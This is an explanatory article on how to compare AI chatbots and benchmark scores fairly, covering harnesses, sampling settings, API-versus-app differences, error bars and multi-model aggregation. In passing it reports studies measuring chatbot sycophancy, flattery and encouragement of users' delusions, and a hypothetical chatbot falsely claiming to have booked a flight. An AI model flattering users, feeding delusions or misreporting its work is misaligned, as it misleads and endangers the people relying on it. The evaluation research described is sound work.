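# Comparing AI chatbots fairly, and whether combining several answers makes them better

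## What is compared when two chatbots are compared

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. Two of the best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Someone who wants to know which is better can look up test scores, read the results of public votes, or put the same question to both and compare the answers. Each of these results depends partly on the AI inside the chatbot and partly on what surrounds it: the instructions the company adds, the tools the program can use, the settings, the rule for marking answers, and chance. Some chatbots also send a request to several AIs, or to one AI several times, and combine the answers. Their makers usually present this as a way to get better answers, a claim that also has to be tested by comparison.

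### The model, the harness and the product

A chatbot is built around a model, a network trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. A model alone cannot open a web page or look up last week's conversation. The software around it does that, and engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. The harness includes the tools, the memory, the instructions sent to the model with the user's words, and the rules for retrying a failed step and for stopping. The product a customer uses combines a model, a harness, default settings and a subscription tier, and the company can change any of them.

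When chatbots only answered questions, testers could ignore most of this. Current models also use tools to work through long tasks. OpenAI's guidance for outside organisations that test its models, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), treats the harness as part of what a test measures. A harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler harness.

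The difference can matter even for a single short question. Suppose someone asks Claude which of Anthropic's models is the newest, first in the Claude app and then through the application programming interface (API), which lets a programmer's own software send text to a model and receive text back. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the app starts every conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, which includes up-to-date information about the company's models. Anthropic revises this prompt from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, where the model receives only what the programmer sends. If the programmer sends only the question, the model has to rely on its training data, which may well predate the newest release. The app could then give the right answer and the API an outdated one, even though both use the same model. A tester who tried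 Claude through the API and a rival through its app might conclude that the rival's model was more up to date.

An outsider also cannot fully reproduce the app by copying its instructions into an API request. Anthropic publishes only one version of the core system prompt for each current model, and uses that version in only some of the chats without web search. All other chats, including every chat with web search, use unpublished versions.

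Small differences arise even between two OpenAI services for programmers, the API and the Playground, a web page where developers try out prompts before writing code. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs the API* traces these differences partly to defaults. If a request leaves out a setting, the API uses its own default, which may not match the Playground's. Two requests that look the same can also differ in extra spaces or line endings.

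A product's name is an even poorer guide to what ran. When ChatGPT's ordinary chat moved to GPT-6 in October 2026, subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got GPT-6 Sol, while the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The "Pro" reasoning option ran on a third model, GPT-6 Astra, so three people who tried ChatGPT that month could have used three different models. The model could also change from one week to the next for a person who changed no settings. On October 26, OpenAI warned some subscribers to its Work feature that their preset might switch from GPT-6.1 Sol at a light setting to GPT-6.1 Terra at a medium one.

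A comparison that other people can check therefore has to name the whole configuration, not just the model. A configuration is one model in one harness with one fixed set of settings. OpenAI uses a slightly wider definition that also includes the test conditions.

### Benchmarks, samples and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be exam questions with one right answer, or bugs in real software for the model to fix. The tester runs a configuration on every task, applies the rule, and usually reports the share of tasks it passed.

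That share can differ from one occasion to the next because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one. A different draw early in an answer can change the rest of it. An answer produced this way is called a sample.

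Temperature is the setting that controls how much samples vary. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5, so the most probable token is chosen more often. At 2, the probabilities are about 47%, 33% and 19%, so the less probable tokens are chosen more often. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of choosing the most probable token approaches 100%.

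The University of New Mexico's teaching page *The temperature parameter* (2026) illustrates this with requests for an unconventional name for a cat. At a temperature of 0.2, all three samples gave some version of "Sir Whiskerflame", but each was worded differently. So a low temperature narrows the range of answers without making them identical. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Anthropic warns that the same input can still produce different outputs on separate calls to its API.

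Testers cannot set the temperature on several recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the setting from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that a request which sets a temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. Testers can still set the reasoning effort on these models, which guides how much the model thinks before it answers. Lower effort favours speed and uses fewer tokens, while OpenAI says higher effort gives better responses. If two testers each report a score for GPT-6.1 Sol, one may have run it at low effort and the other at max.

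Scoring also needs care. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building such tests, sorts scorers into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it can reject a valid answer that does not match the expected pattern. A second model can mark open-ended work, but its marks vary and need checking against human ones. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are slower and much more expensive.

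The scorer must also check the right thing. If a chatbot reports that it has booked a flight, a scorer that reads only the conversation will pass it even if no reservation exists. Checking the airline's database would catch the error. Even a careful rule can give the wrong result. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy, and Anthropic judged its solution better for the customer than the expected one. An audit of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, found that a task could ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the scoring code looked in one particular place. A model could therefore lose the point for a reason that has little to do with ability.

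### Two kinds of comparison

Once the harness counts as part of the system, a tester has to decide whether to hold it constant. OpenAI accepts both choices but says each supports a different claim.

In a controlled comparison, every model gets the same tasks, scoring and budget. The tester also uses the same harness for every model, or a small set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. The result supports a claim of the form "A outperforms B under this shared setup". The research organisation METR, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, for example, uses shared tasks, one scoring method and a few reusable harnesses. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to different testing software, it announced the change and retested models with the new setup. Without retesting, a difference between an old score and a new one might have come from the change in tasks or software.

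The alternative is to give each system the setup in which it performs best, within the tools, effort and expense that a capable user would reasonably accept. OpenAI calls this strong elicitation and asks testers who rank systems this way to label the result a system-to-system comparison. They should also report the budget, the cost and the time, since these may now differ between the two sides. OpenAI concedes that a special harness for every task and system would be ideal but is impractical at present, so the test measures the best performance that testers have managed to get, which may be well below what the system can do.

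The two approaches can disagree about the winner because a feature of the harness need not help every model equally. One such feature is compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long task's history as the record grows, so that the model does not lose them when the text exceeds what it can take in at once. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long computer-security exercises when the harness had compaction. Now imagine two models, A and B, and a benchmark of 100 long tasks. In a plain shared harness A completes 60 tasks and B completes 52. Each then moves to the harness that suits it best. A gains little and completes 63, while B, which had been losing track of its work, completes 71. (The numbers are invented.)

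| Setup | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Same plain harness for both | 60 | 52 | A |
| Best harness for each | 63 | 71 | B |

Both results are fair, but neither proves that one model is simply better. The first row is the relevant one for a firm that already runs its own plain harness and is choosing a model for it, while the second is relevant to a firm that is free to adopt either system whole.

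A shared harness can still favor one system. If the tester in this example had chosen a shared harness with compaction, the comparison would have been just as controlled, but B might have won. For tests of programming ability, OpenAI suggests Codex CLI, an open-source harness that can give every system the same tools. Because Codex CLI is OpenAI's own product, a competitor could reasonably wonder whether it suits OpenAI's models best. Committing to several harnesses in advance reduces that worry, although someone still has to choose them.

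It is harder to defend mixing the two methods, where a company runs its own model in a carefully tuned harness and its rival's in a basic one, then presents the difference as a difference between models. An ordinary user who tries the same question in two apps is comparing products with their default settings, on a particular plan and a particular day. This is a reasonable way to choose a subscription, but the result is weak evidence about the underlying models, because the conditions are not equal and the products may not be at their best.

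### Harnesses that combine several answers

Some harnesses also contain an aggregator, which produces a single answer from several samples, drawn from one model or from different models. Aggregation takes four main forms. To see how they differ, suppose that five samples for an arithmetic problem give the answers 42, 42, 40, 42 and 38.

Voting returns the most frequent answer, here 42. It requires a program that can tell whether two answers match, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays. Selecting uses a scorer or check to pick one candidate. If a program can test each answer against the problem's conditions and only 40 satisfies them, selecting returns 40, even though most of the candidates gave other answers. In merging, a model reads all five candidates and writes a new answer, perhaps combining a step from one with a correction from another. Debating adds at least one more round,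 in which the models see one another's answers and reasoning and respond or revise. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer.

Much current software uses several agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) without aggregating in this sense. According to OpenAI, the GPT-6 Pro option in ChatGPT has been able since October 2026 to run multiple agents in parallel on different parts of a task. This is mainly a division of labour. The agents' results must be combined at the end, as in merging, but they are not rival answers to the same question, so agreement among them is not the aim.

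A company that says its product gives better answers because it consults several models needs to give the same details as for any other comparison: which configuration the product was compared with, which tasks and scoring rule were used, and how much computing each system used. Five samples use roughly five times as much computing as one, so a test of a five-sample system against a single answer does not hold computing equal.

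Microsoft sells a product of this type. Its Copilot assistant includes Researcher, an agent that writes reports using material from the web and a customer's own files. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a mode called Critique, in which one of OpenAI's GPT models writes a report and Claude then goes over it to strengthen its structure and completeness. Another mode, Model Council, sends the same question to GPT and Claude at the same time. It keeps both reports in full and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. The reader does the final aggregation by choosing one report or combining the two, which Microsoft says they can do "with higher confidence". Model Council is available through an early-access programme, and its features may change.

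Microsoft has also published a score for Critique. Its blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reported an improvement of 7.0 points, with a standard error of 1.9, on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in ten fields. The post put the gain at 13.88% over Perplexity Deep Research running Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the paper that introduced DRACO. The rivals' scores came from that paper but the score for Researcher with Critique did not, so this is a comparison between whole systems.

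## How test settings and access to the model change the score

Two teams' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because the benchmark fixes only the questions and the right answers. Each team still decides how to put the questions to the model, where to run it and how to interpret its replies. *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, illustrates these decisions with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Each question is worth about half a percentage point of the score.

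### One question, from prompt to score

Before sending a question, the tester's software places it in a prompt template, a fixed text that tells the model how to answer. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found that no two used the same template and settings.

| Program | Instruction sent with the question | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---:|
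| EleutherAI | Give the correct answer, thinking step by step | None | 0 |
| OpenAI simple-evals | Think step by step, then give the letter on the last line | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Give the letter of the final answer | None | 1 |
| Groq openbench | Give the letter on the last line | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Prompt wording affects scores less than it used to. Modern reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can usually handle any sensible template on a simple exam. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. That six-point range is about 12 questions, but the score varied by about as much when the setup stayed the same, so the range does not show that one template is better than another.

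For its own published results, Epoch AI leaves the system prompt empty and uses each model's default temperature. The rule is consistent, but two models can still run at different temperatures.

The software then sends the prompt through an API. Many companies accept requests in the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, so a tester can use one program for almost every model. However, using this format can lower a model's score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, when testers use its Responses API instead. Anthropic supports only some of its own API's features in the Chat Completions format.

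MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a much larger difference on tau-bench, in which the model being tested deals with a customer played by a second model. Its model scored 23 percentage points higher through MiniMax's own API implementation than through the standard format. MiniMax has an interest in reporting a high score. Still, a tester who used the standard format for every model, to treat them equally, could have scored MiniMax's model far too low. The format probably matters more in a long exchange like this than in a one-question exam, since it can affect how much of its earlier work the model receives at each turn.

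When a developer lets others download a model, many companies can host it, and Epoch AI found that the choice of host could change the score considerably. It ran several such models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs for each, and every model's score differed between hosts. If a request still failed after three retries, the software counted the question as wrong.

Many of the differences had little to do with the model's ability. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived in a short time. Others returned empty or truncated answers. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA-Diamond properly, and several providers set a lower limit. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, it gives no answer. If a provider cut off ten answers that would have been right, the score would fall by about five points.

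Lost settings can be hard to notice. When Epoch AI reached Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, the correct reasoning effort setting was not passed on, so gpt-oss performed the same whether effort was set to low, medium or high. Someone who had tested the model only through this route might have concluded that more reasoning did not help.

Providers also handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Developers and hosts tend to fix such bugs over time, so scores that outsiders publish in the first days after a release deserve the most caution. Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain in its public results, but here it counted errors as wrong answers to show how much providers can complicate a test.

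Software has to find the chosen letter in each answer. Most versions of GPQA-Diamond search for a pattern such as "Answer: C", which works best when the template tells the model to use that form. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used pattern matching with a second model as a backup. They then checked 1,280 items from their lowest-scoring runs by hand, mainly ones that the software had marked wrong or could not read, and agreed with the software on 98.7%. With that kind of check, extraction errors are unlikely to explain a gap of several points. The risk is greater when a second model has to judge a free-form answer or play a customer, because the choice of that model can change the score considerably.

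Finally, the tester turns the marks into a percentage, and must also choose how to count any problems that were not run. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of technical difficulties with the rest. A model that solved 350 problems would score 73.4% if the tester left out the 23 that were not run, and 70% if the tester counted them as failures.

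Tests can go wrong in many ways, but when Epoch AI ran GPQA itself on models released between 2023 and 2025, most of its results were close to the scores the developers had reported. A published score is therefore fairly good evidence when the exam is short and the model runs on its developer's own API. The details of access need checking first when the task is long or when a newly released model runs on an outside host.

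### What a tester cannot fix in an app

A tester who uses an API can choose most of these settings. In a consumer phone or web app, the company chooses them and can change them without notice. It sets the system prompt and decides which model receives a request (called routing), whether the chatbot searches the web, and what the chatbot remembers about the user.

A chatbot's memory of its users can be enough to make it answer the same question differently for different people. Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked ChatGPT users to paste a set prompt into their own accounts. They found that the answers could differ from those of a model that had no information about the user.

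A fair test of the app itself has to remove as many other differences from the API as possible. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested seven systems: two ChatGPT models, three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash in two modes. They put the same questions to the web app and the API five times each. They turned off memory and tools, opened a fresh chat for every question, and submitted each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other. They could not turn off web search in Gemini, so they added an instruction not to use it.

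All seven systems scored higher through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. The 4.6-point gap is about as large as the difference between the API scores of GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

Some individual gaps were much larger. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the app on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That test gives the chatbot two versions of a personal dispute with the moral roles reversed, and the chatbot loses the point if it sides with the writer both times. A few scores were higher in the app. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9% in the app and 91.5% through the API.

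Some systems lost more points in their apps than others did, so the app ranking often differed from the API ranking. On the bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking was 1.3 points ahead of GPT 5.3 Instant through the API and 3.1 points behind it in the app. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.96 on a knowledge test with scores from 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, a general exam on which every system scored between about 92% and 96%. When scores are that close, chance can also change the order, so the apps may not have caused all of the disagreement. A wide lead through the API will probably hold in the app, but a lead of a point or two may not.

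The researchers also tried to make the API behave like the app by adding publicly circulated system prompts for five of the systems. This made the API's answers less consistent, close to the level of the app, but the average accuracy gap, counting differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. In the two benchmarks they tried, changing the temperature had no clear effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning made a difference for only one model on one benchmark.

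The cause is therefore uncertain. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the app and the API may not have used the same model. Companies do not usually reveal which model version an app uses, so Wang and colleagues had to match each app to the API model with the closest name.

An app with a lower exam score can still behave better in other ways. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half in the app and half through the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user who was manic or believed in conspiracy theories or grand pseudo-scientific ideas. Human graders recorded flattery, encouragement of delusions and other harmful behaviour, weighted by its strength. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of this behaviour through the API as in the app, and it directed the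 user to outside help 40 times as often in the app. The difference was smaller for ChatGPT-5, which did better through the API. Each combination of model and access had only 14 conversations, and the graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers relied on.

Testing safety through the API would have made ChatGPT-4o look more dangerous than it was in the app, and ChatGPT-5 look safer than it was.

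Web search adds another difference, since the answer also depends on what the chatbot finds. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini apps three times each in September 2026, without logging in. As soon as an app had answered, their software sent the same question to the company's API with search available. They then compared the websites each answer displayed as sources. They measured overlap as the number of sites in both answers divided by the number in either. If two answers show three sites each and share one, the overlap is one in five, or 20%.

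| Answers compared | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|
| App with app, question repeated | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API with API, question repeated | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| App with API | 12.0% | 14.8% |

Search results vary even when the same request is repeated, so without the first two rows, an overlap of 12% might look like ordinary variation. Repeats were typically about two hours apart, whereas the API request followed the app's answer by a fraction of a second, so elapsed time cannot explain why the app and the API had less in common than the repeats did. ChatGPT's API also showed more manufacturers' sites, such as Nvidia's and Asus's, while its app showed more technology publications, such as TechRadar. A researcher asking whether ChatGPT's shopping advice relies on manufacturers would therefore get a different answer from the API than from the app.

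The model may also account for part of this difference. ChatGPT did not show logged-out users which model was answering. The researchers asked the chatbot which model it was and relied on its answer, but they could not confirm it.

### The same questions every day

A test that lasts a day or two cannot show whether a chatbot will give the same answer next week. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began publishing evidence on this in October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. These were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five chatbots in an accuracy report covered by TRT Haber's Turkish news story *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine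 tabi tutuldu*.

Full Fact's staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple matters of fact, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out five criteria for judging the answers:

- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
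- **Transparency:** the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** the information is current, and the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** the answer stays materially the same over time and when the user words the question differently.
- **Civic responsibility:** answers on democratically important questions are balanced, do not amplify misinformation and help people take part.

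Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive civic questions. The recurring problem was that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, which can matter a great deal to someone checking what they are entitled to. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The chatbots were also inconsistent in attributing claims to sources.

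In a handful of cases, Full Fact found clear failures of consistency, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer. These failures are the hardest to interpret. A chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may have produced a different sample, found a better web page or received an update. One answer a day is not enough to distinguish these causes, but asking the question several times in new chats on both days would help. If Sunday's answers disagree with one another, chance alone may explain the change. Five wrong answers on Sunday followed by five right ones on Monday would suggest that something changed overnight.

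Consistency can also conflict with timeliness. When the government changes a rule, the correct answer changes, so a chatbot that keeps repeating the old answer is consistent but wrong. A program that only compared the text of the answers from day to day would miss this error and flag harmless changes of wording. Judging the answers by hand takes time, because twenty-two questions asked once a day for ten weeks produce about 1,540 answers from each chatbot.

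The findings also apply only to the versions Full Fact tested, and a reader on another plan could get better or worse answers on the same day.

### Realism and repeatability

The main reason to test an app is that people use it. Evidence from Kirgis and colleagues and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggests that an API test can give badly wrong results about how the app behaves, such as whether ChatGPT directs a distressed user to outside help or which shops and magazines it cites. A firm that plans to build its own software on the model will use the API, so the app's score matters much less to it.

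Testing an app is slow, however. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the companies' defences against automated use. At that rate, asking all 28,659 questions in their six general benchmarks would take about 24 days, so they used 858 of them. The companies' terms of service may also restrict automated use of the apps, which would make it harder for another team to check the result.

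Apps also need more reruns than APIs to give a dependable score, because their results vary more between runs. When Wang and colleagues asked the same question twice, the two answers were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the app. The gap was much larger for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, at 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in the app.

Results from an API are not perfectly repeatable either. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model name twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. They used the names chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, which can refer to a new version whenever the company releases one. A dated name, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, is meant to stay with one version, so it is better for a test that someone will want to repeat.

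The most informative design tests the app and a dated API model as close together in time as possible. If both scores change on the same day, the questions, the scoring or the information on the web may have changed. If only the app's score changes, the cause is more likely to be a change to the product. The tester should keep the full answers with the date, the plan and any model name shown on the screen, because the app may change during the study. This happened while the American organisation States United was examining how well AI platforms answer voters' questions. According to its *AI and Elections*, Google's AI began replacing its written summaries with bare lists of links on or around February 2, 2026, more noticeably for election questions than for others. Outsiders can no longer test the version that produced the earlier answers.

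## How to tell a real improvement from an apparent one

Even when a tester controls every setting, the higher-scoring system may not be better. Luck alone can produce a difference of several points. A system can also score higher because it used more computing power, or because it passed some tasks without doing them.

### How much of a score is luck

The standard error of a score measures how far chance typically moves it from its true value. Other sciences have long reported standard errors, but AI developers often just put the highest score in bold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to apply the usual methods to language models. He treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, and the true score as the one the model would get on the whole pool.

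If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that scores 77% on the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond, this is √(0.77 × 0.23/198) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 71% to 83%. Epoch AI's averages for gpt-oss under different prompts, from 74% to 80%, would all fit inside it. The differences between them were not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced them.

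Asking more questions reduces the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many, so a tester would need almost 800 to bring it down to 1.5 points.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller took this into account for results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP was three times as large as the simple formula's estimate. On MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics problems in different languages, it was nearly twice as large.

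A small standard error does not make a comparison fair. Microsoft's reported gain for its Critique mode was more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. But the standard error does not account for any differences between Microsoft's testing methods and those of the team that tested the rivals.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Suppose an old model gets 152 of the 198 questions right (76.8%) and a new one gets 164 (82.8%), a lead of 6.1 points. If a reader has only the two scores, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 4.0 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to +14, so the new model could be slightly worse.

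Both models answered the same questions, though, and a tester who kept the individual results can do better. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each question. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | New model right | New model wrong |
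|---|---:|---:|
| **Old model right** | 145 | 7 |
| **Old model wrong** | 19 | 27 |

The models had the same result on 172 questions, which give no information about which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 26. The new model was right on 19 of these and the old one on 7. If the models were equally good, each question would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so luck is a fairly poor explanation. Pairing the results reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.0 points to 2.5, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points.

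The two percentages alone could not have shown this. If the new model had won 39 questions and lost 27, the scores would have been the same, but coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Outsiders cannot make this more precise comparison when a company publishes only its overall score.

Counting how many benchmarks each model wins can also be misleading. Miller gives an invented example in which one model, Dreadnought, beats another, Galleon, on two benchmarks out of three. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 and 2.7 points, with paired standard errors of 2.1 and 1.7, so both leads could be luck. Galleon leads by only 2.5 points on the third, but that benchmark has 5,000 questions and the standard error is 0.7, so this is the only convincing lead of the three.

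### Running the same test again

A model's benchmark score depends on which questions the benchmark contains and which answers the model happens to give on that run. Rerunning the same configuration on the same tasks shows how much the score varies with the model's answers alone.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, running each of the twelve configurations ten times. The best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% in the R2E-Gym harness at a temperature of 0.6. A developer who ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a five-point improvement.

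The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how web software goes through numbered pages. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the code and fixed the bug.

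Lowering the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, and it changed what the researchers were measuring. In the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

Results can vary more between runs when tasks are long. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, the same agent's scores over three runs ranged from 0 to 19 out of 28 points. In the run that scored 0, the agent did not engage with the task.

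Averaging several runs is a better remedy than changing the temperature. Epoch AI notes that testers usually run GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results. Miller's formula for the squared standard error shows how far this can help:

(variance between questions + variance of a single answer / K) / n

Here K is the number of times the model answers each question. Only the second term shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly over the questions, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. The first term is 1/12, and the second is 1/6 when K is 1. Asking every question twice cuts the squared standard error by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

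The number of runs a tester needs depends on the size of the improvement. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real improvement of a given size. Testers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. With the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, this takes:

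| Real improvement | Runs needed for each system |
|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

These figures apply only to the same 500 bugs. A claim about fixing bugs in general is less certain because it also depends on which bugs were chosen. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models would take about 1,000 independent questions under reasonable assumptions, even with no randomness in the answers. With 198 questions, a tester can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least about 13 points when each model answers once, or 7.5 points when each answers ten times. Liu and Han (2026) compare three harnesses with reruns of themselves in *What Does a Harness Buy?* and estimate that a comparison on 45 tasks would miss a difference of a dozen points about half the time.

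A result that is not statistically significant is weak evidence that two systems are equally good, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Developers usually try several versions of a system, with different prompts, settings or combinations of models, and report the one with the highest score. That version may be good, but its score is also likely to be partly luck, so it tends to be too high.

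Suppose a developer tests ten configurations that are all equally good, with a true score of 77%. Each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. Some will come out above 77% and others below, and the developer picks the highest. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the centre. Multiplied by 3 points, that is 4.6 points, so the winner appears to score nearly 82%. The effect grows with the number of attempts:

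| Equally good configurations tried | Average overstatement of the best one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

These figures assume that luck affects each configuration separately. If all ten answer the same questions, they share some of their luck, because an easy set of questions raises every score without helping the developer choose. The winner's lead over the others is therefore usually smaller than the table suggests, but it can still be large enough to matter. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over the ten R2E-Gym runs described above, and its best run was 2.5 points higher, although nothing had changed between runs.

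A fresh test set removes this inflation. The developer chooses a configuration using one set of tasks, often called the development set, then runs the winner on tasks that played no part in the choice. The winner's good luck on the first set doesn't affect its score on the second. In the example, the winner would score 77% on average, with an error as likely to be upward as downward. METR does this when it estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose and adjust a harness on a small development set, then run the system six times on each task in a larger, separate test set.

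The second set is a fair test only until someone uses it to make another choice. A developer who sees a disappointing result, changes the prompt and tries again is now using the second set to choose prompts too. Setting tasks aside also makes each score less precise. If the developer splits 198 questions into two equal halves, the standard error on each half is about 4.2 points, compared with 3 for the full set.

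The baseline, the simpler system that the developer compares the new method against, needs as much tuning as the new method. If a developer picks the best of ten versions of the new method but tries only one version of the baseline, the comparison favors the new method. This is true even on a fresh test set, because the developer has had ten chances to find settings that suit the new method.

Whether a combination of several models counts as an improvement can depend on the baseline. If three models score 70%, 75% and 82%, and a combination of them scores 80%, the combination beats their average by more than four points, but a customer would do better to use the third model alone. The fair baseline is the strongest single model. The developer should identify it on the development set, because choosing it by test score would favour whichever model got lucky on the test.

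### Correct once, usually or always

A tester who runs each task several times has to decide what counts as passing. The loosest measure, called pass@k or coverage, is the share of tasks where at least one of k attempts succeeds. The strictest, pass^k, requires all k attempts to succeed. The ordinary score, pass@1, is the average chance of success on one attempt.

To estimate pass@k and pass^k, Bjarnason and colleagues looked at every way of picking k attempts from the ten they had. If a system solved a task in five of the ten attempts, then of the 252 ways to pick five attempts, one contains only failures and one contains only successes. The task therefore counts as 99.6% of a pass under pass@5 and 0.4% under pass^5. It would count as 50% under a rule that required success in most of the five attempts.

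| Model and harness | All five attempts succeed | Average attempt | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

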